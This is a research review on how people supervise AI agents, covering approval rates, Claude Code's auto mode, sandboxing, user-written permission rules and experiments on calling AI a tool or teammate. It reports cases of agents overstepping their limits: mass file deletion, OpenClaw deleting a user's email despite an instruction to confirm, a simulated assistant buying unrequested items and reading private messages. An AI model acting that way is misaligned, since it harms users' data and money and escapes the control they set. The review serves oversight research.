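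Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than safety. In Anthropic's February study, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users interrupted because they had already received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Interrupting also works only if the user has time to do it. The agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds would have done much of the damage before most people understood what was happening.

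The rise from 5% to 9% may also be partly due to longer turns, which leave more to interrupt. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, each instruction typically led to about five agent actions for novices and about 12 for experts. Combining these figures with the interruption rates gives about one interruption per 100 actions for novices and one per 133 for experts. The calculation is rough, because Anthropic rated expertise at the task in hand, while the February study measured experience by counting sessions. But it means that users who interrupt more often per turn do not necessarily interrupt more often per action.

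Anthropic acknowledges other explanations in its February study. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users start with manual approval because that was the default, so some of the change may be people finding the settings they prefer. Both interpretations could be true of different people, since some users may watch closely while others let the agent run and look away. Comparing interruption rates in sessions with and without automatic approval, for users of similar experience doing similar tasks, would help to separate the two interpretations.

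Anthropic says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but the study measured only users' behavior. Neither it nor the dangerous-command experiment examined whether people regarded Claude as a tool or a colleague. A user may stop approving each step because they see Claude as a colleague who has earned some independence or as a program that has proved reliable, and the usage data would be the same in either case.

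### Automated review becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions (also reported by Hall, 2026, in *PSA*). On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Auto mode allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent then looks for another way to do the task. In Claude Code, manual approval returns if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that, across all use of Claude Code, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

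Switching to auto mode probably means tighter containment for users who approved nearly everything, even though they see fewer prompts, but it may not for careful users. In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and it missed 17% of them. The company conceded that switching was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviewed every action. It has since strengthened the system, but still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

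The new default also makes usage records harder to interpret. Under the old default, users who wanted fewer prompts had to change a setting or write a rule. Now only users who switch back to manual approval reveal a preference. Those who stay in auto mode may trust the agent, trust the automated check more than their own attention, or never have opened the settings.

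## How developers and other users decide what an agent may do

Usage records show which requests people approved, but rarely why. Salerno, Gao and colleagues therefore interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 115 using answer options drawn from the interviews. They published the results in October 2026 as *Let the Agent Do It?*. Eight survey respondents had not noticed agents asking for permission, which left 107 for the questions about permissions.

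### What developers refuse and what they let through

Of the 107 respondents, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% would never give it their email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never give it root access, which lets a program change anything on the computer. Only 23.4% would never let an agent delete files, but 69.2% were less willing to allow this than to grant other requests. One interviewee described an agent asking to delete a computer's entire C drive. This interviewee relied on backups and preferred to delete files personally when deletion was justified.

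People were more willing to grant a request when it carried less risk or had a narrower scope. Read-only access made 98.1% more comfortable, and clear bounds on access made 81.3% more willing to grant it. If the request did not fit the task, 67.3% were less willing. Trust in the tool or its vendor, from experience or reputation, made 57.0% more willing. Limits on the agent persuaded more people than trust did, though the figures show only how many people chose each reason, not how much weight they gave it.

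People also read riskier requests more closely. About three-quarters (76.6%) took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. But a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike. Another, with three hours to deliver work, would read nothing and ship the code if it passed a test.

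Respondents are probably less careful than the survey suggests. When asked about their attention in general, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default.

Claude Code users approve well over 90% of prompts, which is compatible with firm refusals because agents may seldom ask for passwords or root access. But developers do not always read requests closely enough to refuse them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. They found that 21% often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without looking closely at the request. For access to the internet or to connected tools, the figure was 36%.

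Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its actions carefully. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code later may not reveal a harmful action, because a command can delete a file or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

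Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how many requests they approve. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that some developers may pay less attention to approvals because they watch the agent's output instead.

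### Why developers welcome a sandbox

An isolated environment made 82.2% of respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* more willing to grant permission. Three interviewees also said they paid less attention when the agent was working in one. A survey respondent wanted to restrict agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention. A developer in Wu and colleagues' survey similarly wanted to decide exactly what an agent could access "without having to supervise every action".

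These developers accept containment, and even ask for more of it, because it lets them give the agent more freedom and watch it less. Anthropic recommends its own sandbox for the same reason, saying that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight". But according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code users can choose whether commands in the sandbox run without approval or still need it. Both modes have the same restrictions on files and network access, so this choice determines whether the sandbox replaces human checking or adds to it.

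It can be sensible for developers to check an agent's work less when a sandbox limits the damage from errors. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of error and a two-minute check catches 80% of errors. If an error would waste eight hours of work, the check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 480 = 7.68 minutes, so it is well worth doing. If a sandbox limits the loss to half an hour, the same check saves an average of only 0.48 minutes, and the developer should skip it.

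A sandbox changes this calculation only for the damage it prevents. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. A sandbox around the workspace would have allowed those changes. A developer who stops checking because the agent is in a sandbox may therefore miss mistakes that are as serious as they would be without one.

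The user also has to make sure that the sandbox is running. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed, according to Anthropic's documentation. Somebody who has stopped watching could miss the warning. Each new capability also needs configuring, and Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Users therefore spend some of the time they save on permission prompts maintaining the sandbox.

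Wu and colleagues' survey found no evidence that the most permissive developers make up for lighter supervision with stronger limits. The researchers compared the autonomy that developers granted agents in each kind of work with the safeguards those developers used. None of the 110 combinations showed a reliable association, though a survey of this size could miss weak ones. Greater autonomy did go with approving more actions without close review in 48 of 77 combinations.

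Developers also wanted reliability more often than limits before granting agents more autonomy. In answers to an open question, 66% mentioned reliability, 35% wanted to see what the agent was doing and why, 34% wanted limits such as permissions and security safeguards, and 19% wanted to be able to contain or undo mistakes.

Even experienced users may want agents to consult them regularly. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a way for coding agents to learn when to consult a developer, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

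### An instruction is weaker than a limit

A user can also tell an agent to ask first. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

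Yue first tried the agent on a test inbox, where it worked well for weeks and gained her trust on small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. But her real inbox was much larger, and there the agent no longer followed the instruction that had worked in the trial. Ahmed mentions "compaction effects" as part of the difficulty. In compaction, an agent condenses its record of a long session to make room for more, and the condensed version can omit an instruction.

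Yue called this a "rookie mistake", but testing the agent on unimportant email first was a reasonable precaution. The trial gave her good evidence about small inboxes but little about large ones. It could have misled her just as easily whether she thought of OpenClaw as a program or as an assistant who had completed a trial period. An enforced limit, such as an account without permission to delete, would have protected the email even if the agent lost the instruction.

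### An experiment with rules that users write themselves

Yan, whose paper begins with this incident, tested whether people could protect themselves better by setting enforced rules in advance. In August 2026, 113 people in three groups supervised the same simulated assistant. One group was the 34 participants described earlier, who had to approve every action. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

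In the second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, this model could not block anything, so the participant made every refusal.

The third group first set four rules, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each kind of action, participants chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or could never do it, and the system then enforced their choices. Five harmless actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically.

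| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on rules and decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved every action, but did not reliably save time overall. All three groups allowed most of the necessary actions.

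The rules rarely allowed overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant attempted 245 acts of overreach in this group. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules permitted 15. Participants decided on the other 199 and approved 133, so 90% of the 148 acts that went ahead had the user's explicit approval.

The approval rate of 66.8% is not directly comparable with the 40.3% in the group that approved everything. Participants who wrote "never" rules saw no prompts for the actions those rules covered, and they may have been the people most likely to refuse. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because even if participants would have refused all 46 actions that a rule decided for them, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%.

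Fatigue is not an obvious explanation either, because the people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved everything. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel that they had already taken precautions, but Yan's data can't be used to test this. The whole arrangement also differed between the groups, not just who wrote the rules. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among participants who had joined before then.

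Some of the overreach may have been welcome. All 31 rule-writers who saw the request to phone the airport and confirm the flight approved it, and many people might be glad of such a call. The request to read private messages is harder to explain this way. Of the 23 rule-writers who saw it, 17 approved it, compared with 12 of 34 people in the group that reviewed every action.

### Wanting control without committing to a rule

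An "ask" rule keeps the user in control, but the user must still decide each case as it comes up. It was a reasonable choice because three of Yan's four categories contained both necessary actions and overreach, so "allow" could permit an unwanted purchase and "never" could block the user's ride to the airport. The 16 "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions.

Individual participants' views also varied within a category. Before the simulated day, each person had considered two examples of each kind of action, such as paying a small fee to complete a requested booking and buying an extra that nobody had requested. Rule-writers gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of 140 cases, and 53 of those 66 became "ask" rules. Somebody who would allow the fee but not the extra could not express that in a single rule about spending.

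But broad categories do not explain all of the reluctance. In 22 cases, the participant had answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, yet the participant chose the matching rule in only 11 of them. For requests for private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", although all such requests in the experiment were overreach. Participants could not have known this in advance, so they may have wanted to leave room for a useful request.

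Choosing "ask" makes sense only if the user expects to refuse unwanted requests later. An agent might make ten requests to spend money, six of them useful and four unwanted. If making a useful purchase by hand takes five minutes and cancelling an unwanted one takes 20, a "never" rule takes up 30 minutes of the user's time and an "allow" rule takes up 80. Answering ten prompts at nine seconds each, about the average for the "ask" rules in the experiment, takes 1.5 minutes. For a user who approves every useful purchase and refuses every unwanted one, "ask" is easily the best rule.

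If the same user approves two-thirds of the unwanted purchases, close to the rate in the experiment, cancelling them takes another 53 minutes, for a total of about 55. That is much worse than "never". In this example, "ask" is better than "never" only for people who approve fewer than about 36% of unwanted requests. People who overestimate how carefully they will check requests will choose "ask" too often, even if they know exactly how often the agent goes too far.

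Participants sometimes approved requests for overreach that they had earlier said the assistant should never carry out. An "ask" rule sent them 56 such requests, and they approved 24. Some may have reconsidered for good reason once they saw the details, since a $12 insurance policy may look more acceptable than an unspecified extra. Still, developers who say they would never grant root access or share sensitive data may also approve a particular request that seems useful.

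People may also not notice that their protection is weak. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between groups, even though the participants who wrote rules let through the most overreach.

Yan proposes building narrower rules from the user's own decisions. If a user repeatedly approves messages to one colleague, the system could offer to allow those messages automatically and keep asking about messages to anyone else. The interface could also show examples of the requests that an "ask" rule would send back to the user and estimate how many there would be. Before a reversible action, it could give the user a few seconds to cancel.

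### What remains for the view of the agent to explain

Risk, scope and fatigue explain most of what these two studies found. Developers refuse the actions that could do the most damage, allow more within clear limits, and read less carefully when requests are repetitive or a deadline is close. Yan's participants hesitated to write firm rules partly because the categories were broad. The higher approval rate among rule-writers remains unexplained, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they felt more warmly towards the assistant than the other groups.

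Neither study measured whether people saw the agent as a colleague. Yan told all participants that the job was "like supervising a new assistant", so this description cannot explain the differences between the groups, though it may have affected how much they all approved. Respondents to the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* could say that they trusted a tool, but none of the reported answer options concerned the agent's role. Some developers describe an AI as a partner, and that view could have contributed to the trust that 57.0% gave as a reason for granting permission, but so could a record of reliable work by an agent they regarded purely as software.

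Developers' views of agents could explain more of the differences between individuals. Wu and colleagues asked developers how independently they let agents work in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. On average, agents got only a little less autonomy in security work than in documentation, although developers say that risk guides their decisions. Developers who give agents more autonomy in one kind of work seem to do so in others too.

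Seeing an agent as a colleague may be one reason people supervise it less, but there are other possible reasons. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers in which people with more experience of AI and more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy. Some respondents may also tend to choose high numbers on any scale. Researchers who added a question about the agent's role to a survey would have to account for these differences before attributing lighter supervision to the belief that the agent is a colleague.

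## Whether users who see a partner check its work less

Users form their own ideas of what an AI system is from instructions, experience and guesswork, whatever its maker calls it. If careless checking comes from a wrong idea of the system, explaining how it works should help. Researchers distinguish two kinds of mental model that an explanation could change. A functional model covers what a system can be used for and how to use it, while a structural model also covers how it works. For example, a driver with a functional model of adaptive cruise control knows which button sets the speed. With a structural model, the driver also knows how the car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, and may guess when the measurement will fail.

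### An experiment with faulty writing suggestions

Drivers who understand the logic of cruise control are better at overriding it when it does something unsafe. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested whether the same is true of people using an AI writing assistant. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such assistants and gave them up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer-service job. When participants pressed Tab, the assistant suggested up to five ways to continue the text, which they could insert, edit or ignore. The researchers put a spelling or grammar error in two of every five suggestions.

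Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant, which was meant to give them a functional model of it. The other half, the structural group, watched a nine-minute video that covered the same material and also explained that a language model generated the suggestions, that the program filtered them, and that the text already in the letter affected what came next. The longer video improved their understanding. In a quiz before the writing task, 79% of the structural group knew about the filtering, compared with 21% of the functional group.

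The researchers measured oversight by recording how participants requested, accepted and edited suggestions. They also used Grammarly to count the errors left in the finished letters.

| Average per participant | Functional model | Structural model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suggestions accepted, as a share of requests | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| Text deleted soon after accepting it, as a share of accepted text | 17.3% | 17.9% |
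| Share of the letter the participant typed | 60.9% | 57.8% |
| Share of accepted suggestions that contained an error | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Rating of ease of use, out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.38 |

Better understanding did not improve checking. The two groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, but the structural group's letters contained more errors. If the videos had made no difference, a gap in errors this large would appear in only about one experiment in 40. The two groups' letters were rated equally good for relevance, flow and tone.

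People in both groups checked the suggestions to some extent. If they had chosen at random, about 40% of the suggestions they accepted would have contained an error. In interviews, they all said they had noticed errors, so a belief that the assistant was flawless does not explain why the structural group let more errors through.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people relied on it too much. But they did not ask participants how much they trusted the assistant. The structural group found it easier to use, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also suggest that this group may have paid more attention to what the suggestions said than to their spelling.

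The extra errors may not all have come from the assistant. Grammarly checked the whole letter, and participants had typed about 60% of it themselves. In the structural group, 14 of the 24 people were not native English speakers, compared with 8 of 24 in the functional group. The structural group also accepted more faulty suggestions, about three in a 300-word letter against two, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for native language. A pilot with eight people had found the opposite, with errors in 22% of the suggestions accepted by the functional group and 11% of those accepted by the structural group. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that explanations greatly improve checking, but only weak evidence that they make it worse.

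Neither video called the assistant a partner, so the experiment did not test the effect of seeing it as one. But the longer video described it as a machine that predicts and filters text. If thinking of an AI as a machine were enough to make people check it carefully, the structural group should have done better.

Some participants made their own social comparisons. One likened using the assistant to asking a friend for help with a description. Others contrasted it with ChatGPT, which they said wrote the whole text for them. They felt in control because they could choose when to ask for a suggestion and whether to accept it. These participants saw a friend as somebody who helped but left most of the work to them.

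People can also rely too much on an AI they see as a tool. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), a study of AI help with problem solving, found that many users described the AI as a reliable instrument rather than a partner, but it also reports that trust led users to rely on the AI too much.

### Who reviews a teammate's work

People who build AI into a product or workflow must decide its role before anyone uses it. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about how they make this decision. The interviewees repeatedly distinguished between tools and teammates, although the interviewers did not mention either.

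When interviewees treated a language model as a tool, it supplied drafts or suggestions and a person decided what to do with them. That person was responsible for the result, and the company could use its existing reviews and checkpoints. When they treated the model as a teammate, it contributed to the judgement itself, and they found it hard to say who was responsible for a mistake or to set up enforceable reviews. One user-experience researcher said it was "not obvious who owns the outcome anymore".

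Unclear responsibility could weaken checking even if nobody trusts the AI more, because each person may assume that reviewing its work is somebody else's job. But the interviewees mostly responded by narrowing the model's task or adding review steps until it was more like a tool. Some teams gave up on a model they expected to perform well. Interviewees were happier with an AI teammate for brainstorming, where a person still decided which ideas to use.

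The two categories already include the amount of control, which weakens the apparent finding that people contain a teammate more tightly than a tool. Suppose a company uses a model to answer customer complaints. The staff may call the model a tool if an employee approves each reply, and a teammate if it sends replies by itself. The label would then result from the decision about review rather than cause it. The interviews also covered how people planned to use models, so they cannot show how carefully anyone checked the output afterwards.

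Developers who use coding agents seem to have little doubt that humans are responsible for the agents' work. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, surveyed 242 developers in August and September, of whom 171 used agents. Nearly all respondents agreed that developers should answer for an agent's mistakes. Among the agent users, 86% said that a human, alone or mainly, should make the final decision on whether a change is ready to ship.

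The developers surveyed were much more willing to share the review of a change than the final decision that depends on it. Only 36% thought reviewing a change for gaps and risks should be mainly or entirely human work, and another 36% would give it mainly or entirely to the agent. A developer can therefore make the final decision and still do little of the checking. When asked about trust, 36% said they trusted their AI tools more than themselves for many tasks, and this view was more common among heavier users. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and their own contacts, and most respondents worked in Germany, so these percentages are only a rough guide to developers in general.

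"Collaboration" can also mean closer supervision. Ververs and colleagues asked respondents to choose between two ways of working. In a division of labour, the agent works alone while the developer does something else and then inspects the result. In a collaboration, they work through the task together, which requires the developer's "continuous attention" but leaves few misunderstandings. A developer who treats the agent as a partner in this second sense would see more of its work than one who delegates the task and inspects the result.

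The same is true of some people who picture agents as a team. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who had built or experimented with systems of several agents. Some compared the agents to a team of experts or the trades on a building site, and others to software components. Interviewees reported agents getting stuck in loops and passing errors to one another, and the researchers concluded that a person needed to step in at important decisions. In the team comparisons, the agents were mainly one another's colleagues and the user was closer to a client or manager, so someone can talk about a team of agents without seeing any of them as an equal.

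Still, there is some evidence that people check complicated logic less closely when a human colleague wrote it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked reviewers how they verify such logic in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. For changes written by a person, 52.6% said they trusted the author's reasoning, while only 15.0% said they trusted an AI's output if it passed the tests. The two options are not equivalent, and people may not review as they say they do. But if these reviewers came to trust an AI as they trust a human author, they might examine its reasoning less.

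### Expertise could explain both the partner and the missed errors

Even if people who see the agent as a partner catch fewer errors, that view may not be the cause. *From Correctness to Collaboration* proposes that people tend to see a partner when they think the agent knows more than they do, which would also make its work harder for them to check.

The proposal comes from a comparison of two groups of users at one large technology company. One group, the company's own engineers, had written 91 sets of standing rules for a coding agent, often with precise instructions such as running the tests after every change. The other group, which ranged from experienced developers to hobbyists, used a tool for building quick prototypes. The researchers examined 488 of this second group's prompts, some of which told the agent to be an expert programmer or the best designer. The researchers took these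 as a sign that users wanted a partner with knowledge they lacked.

These groups differed in their work as well as their expertise, since the engineers maintained a large body of production code while the others were trying out ideas. Nobody asked either group what they took the agent to be. People may tell an agent to act as an expert simply to get better output. In some of their rules, the engineers also told the agent to challenge poor requests and propose something better, which sounds like an instruction to a partner. The proposal is therefore a plausible interpretation, but the study did not measure the effect or record how well either group checked the agent's work.

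The evidence is stronger that less experienced people find checking harder. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites findings from the software company Sonar that less experienced developers report the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing an agent's output. In the coding experiment with silent defects described earlier, beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%.

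An invented example shows how much this could distort a comparison. Suppose 100 beginners and 100 advanced programmers fix defects at those rates, however they see the agent. Of these, 60 beginners and 20 advanced programmers see it as a partner, and the rest see it as a tool. The 80 people who see a partner would fix an average of 26.8% of the defects, and the 120 who see a tool would fix 43.6%. A survey would show a gap of almost 17 percentage points even though people's view of the agent had no effect.

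Comparing people of equal skill would remove this gap, but it could also hide a real effect. A developer who sees the agent as a partner may hand over a whole part of a program, and after six months may no longer know that part well enough to check it. In that case, seeing the agent as a partner has weakened the checking by reducing the developer's knowledge. A comparison with equally uninformed developers who see the agent as a tool would miss this. To detect it, researchers would need to measure people's knowledge and how they see the agent at the start, then follow the same people over time.

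Following the same people across tasks also helps because their general ability changes little. Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Deliberate in Teams*, surveyed 96 students after each of six assignments in a data analytics course. The students reported whether they had used a language model as an assistant, a peer or an expert, and how they had verified its output. For individual homework, 46.4% of responses described the model as an assistant, 36.0% as a peer and 4.7% as an expert. With records like these, researchers could test whether a student checks the model's output less on assignments where they used it as a peer.

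Nizamani and colleagues instead compared individual assignments with team assignments. Students reported testing AI-written code less when they worked in teams with other students. But the share who did not use a model also rose, from 12.9% to 33.7%, so fewer had any output to test. One of the team assignments also involved no coding.

The survey also separates two roles that the word "partner" can cover. A peer was a model the student worked with back and forth, while an expert was one whose answers the student relied on as authoritative. The partner in *From Correctness to Collaboration* is closer to the expert, because the user expects it to act as a tutor. People may leave an expert's answers unchecked because they think it knows better, and they can do the same with a calculator. To test whether seeing the AI as a colleague matters, researchers need to compare a peer with a tool that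 users consider equally knowledgeable. Experiments that randomly assign the label can do this if the label doesn't also change how competent the AI seems.

### Two communities that wanted different kinds of control

How people see agents might affect what they want to control as well as how carefully they check agents' work. Shi and DiFranzo compared 698 threads from early 2026, about half from each of two Reddit communities. Both communities wanted human control, but the OpenClaw users meant limits on an agent's actions, while the Moltbook community was more concerned with whether to trust what an agent says.

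A program grouped the threads by the words they shared, and one of the researchers gave each group a theme. Human control was the theme of 54.6% of the OpenClaw threads and 20.1% of the Moltbook threads. It still mattered on Moltbook, where posts about human control received more upvotes in total than posts on any other theme except security and privacy.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. The words that best characterised the groups included "agent", "model", "human" and "post", but not "control", "permission" or "approval", so a different analyst might have chosen other themes. The difference in subject matter is clearer, with words such as "local", "file" and "run" typical of the OpenClaw threads and words such as "people" and "consciousness" typical of the Moltbook threads.

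The Moltbook community may have wanted a different kind of control because its members faced different risks, even though they may also have seen agents more as social beings. Somebody who runs an OpenClaw agent can lose files or money, and can prevent this by restricting the agent's access. People who only read Moltbook have no commands to approve, but they must decide whether to believe a post. The same person might want both kinds of control if her own OpenClaw agent started posting on Moltbook. Restricting its access would protect her files, but readers would still need to know that an agent had written the posts and who was responsible for that agent.

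## Experiments that call the same AI a tool, a support or a teammate

Experimenters can randomly assign people to hear the same AI described as a tool, a support or a teammate. This separates the effect of the AI's role from the effects of users' skill and enthusiasm. The results have practical value because employers and vendors choose these names. Hoffa (2026) notes in *Teammate or tool?* that Microsoft and Asana already present their AI agents as teammates.

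### Perceiving a teammate and hearing the word

*What's in a Name?* (2026), published in *Human Factors*, combines a survey with two vignette experiments. It compares three roles, "teammate", "support" and "tool", and tests whether they affect acceptance by changing how much agency and experience people attribute to the AI. In the survey of 751 employees, those who perceived AI as a teammate were more accepting of it. In the experiments, 485 and 505 students responded to written scenarios about an AI. Calling it a "teammate" made it seem more capable of planning and acting, which was associated with greater acceptance, but the word otherwise reduced acceptance.

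The survey and experimental results can both be correct. Months of good work by an AI may lead an employee both to see it as a teammate and to accept it. Enthusiasts may also be quicker to use AI and to describe it in human terms. Reading the word "teammate" in a scenario gives a student neither that experience nor that enthusiasm. The survey therefore shows who accepts AI, and the experiments test what an employer could achieve by changing what the AI is called.

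A smaller German experiment shows that people may not see an AI as a teammate just because it is presented as one. In *Working With AI* (Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues, 2026), 150 people imagined a working day in recruitment or research with an AI that was presented as either a tool or a teammate. They then rated how far they saw it as each. On a five-point scale of teammate perception, those who read about a teammate averaged 2.68 and those who read about a tool averaged 2.56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), the groups averaged about 31 and 28, and most people in both groups still saw the AI as a tool.

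But participants who did see the AI as a teammate trusted it more, whichever scenario they had read. Seeing the AI as a teammate had a correlation of 0.60 with trust, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with team cohesion, the feeling of belonging together, was 0.80.

These correlations partly reflect the wording of the questions. One item for teammate perception was "The AI and I together form a social unit", which is close to a definition of cohesion, and Hoffmann and colleagues concede that the measures of teammate perception and cohesion may capture the same thing. The trust questionnaire included a question about whether the AI was acting in the participant's best interests. Someone who trusts a spreadsheet completely might still hesitate to say it acts in their best interests, so the questionnaire may understate how much people trust a tool.

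Even if seeing the AI as a teammate caused all of that extra trust, the scenario would have changed trust very little. It shifted teammate perception by 0.12 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations. The expected change in trust is that shift times the correlation of 0.60, or 0.09 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 4,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a change that small. So a perceived role can correlate strongly with trust even if the label has almost no effect.

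### How opposing effects can cancel

In *What's in a Name?*, the label's effects partly offset one another. Suppose that calling an AI a teammate raises its perceived agency by *a* points, and that each additional point of agency goes with *b* more points of perceived usefulness. The label's indirect effect through agency is then *a* × *b*. The direct effect, *c*, is whatever difference remains between the groups after allowing for agency. If there are no other paths,

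total effect = *a* × *b* + *c*.

In the third study, the "teammate" label had an indirect effect of +0.10 on perceived usefulness, through perceived agency, and a direct effect of −0.27. To illustrate with invented numbers, the indirect effect would be +0.10 if the label raised perceived agency by 0.25 points and each point of agency went with 0.4 points of usefulness. The gain through agency offsets more than a third of the direct loss, leaving a total effect of −0.17, so people would find the "teammate" somewhat less useful overall.

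A researcher who compared only the average usefulness ratings would see the difference of −0.17 but not the two opposing effects that add up to it. Detecting a difference of 0.17 also takes about 2.5 times as many participants as detecting one of 0.27, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect: (0.27 / 0.17)² ≈ 2.5. If the agency path had been +0.27, the averages would have been equal, and the researcher might have concluded that the label did nothing.

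*What's in a Name?* also considers a path through perceived experience, the capacity to feel. This adds a third term to the sum, so the total could differ from −0.17, which is the net effect of only the other two paths. Two invented values show how. If the label made the AI seem more able to feel and that change raised its perceived usefulness by 0.17, the total would be zero. If that change instead lowered perceived usefulness by 0.10, perhaps because people doubt that a machine with feelings will do dull work reliably, the total would be −0.27.

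A "direct" effect can still have causes that nobody measured. The psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson told Hoffa that ordinary people usually react badly to the idea of AI teammates because it makes them think about their job security and whether treating a machine as a worker devalues them. She also warned that the term could make employees less committed to their organisation. Such worries might explain part of the −0.27, though it is easier to see why they would make an AI unwelcome than why they would make it seem less useful. Readers may also have found the word "teammate" exaggerated and rated the AI lower because of it.

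The total effect is more certain than its split into direct and indirect effects. Random assignment ensures that the label caused the difference between the groups, but the experiment didn't randomly assign the students' beliefs about agency. Some students may have liked the AI in the scenario and rated it as both more capable and more useful for that reason, which would make the estimate of *b* too large. If the true value of *b* were half the estimate, the indirect effect would be +0.05 and the direct effect −0.22, with the same total of −0.17. The direct effect would still be negative, so the general pattern is fairly robust to this problem.

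If the pattern holds, employers who want staff to find an agent useful would do better to describe what it can do than to call it a teammate. For example, they could say that the agent can plan a week's deliveries and reschedule them when a van breaks down, which conveys agency without suggesting that the agent is a colleague.

### Why other experiments found different effects of the label

In *The Purposeful Presentation of AI Teammates* (Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues, 2024), participants judged AI teammates that they had not yet worked with. They felt slightly more secure in their jobs and were slightly more willing to adopt the AI when it was called a tool instead of a teammate. They accepted an AI that shared responsibility for a task equally with humans, but they generally felt less secure the more responsibility it had. In a second study, endorsements from coworkers and a record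 of good past experience reduced this effect.

*Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate* (Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result among people who actually worked with an AI. In the study, 778 people did an online task with a commercially available language model. Presenting the model as a teammate significantly increased trust, and people spoke to it in more positive terms.

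One explanation is that these participants could see how well the model worked and were not at risk of losing a job to it, while people who read a scenario about a workplace may think first of the threat to their own jobs. The two experiments also measured different things, and an employee could both trust an AI teammate's work and fear for her job because she trusts it. Whatever the explanation, an employer cannot assume that a label will affect people who read an advertisement the same way it affects staff who use the agent every day.

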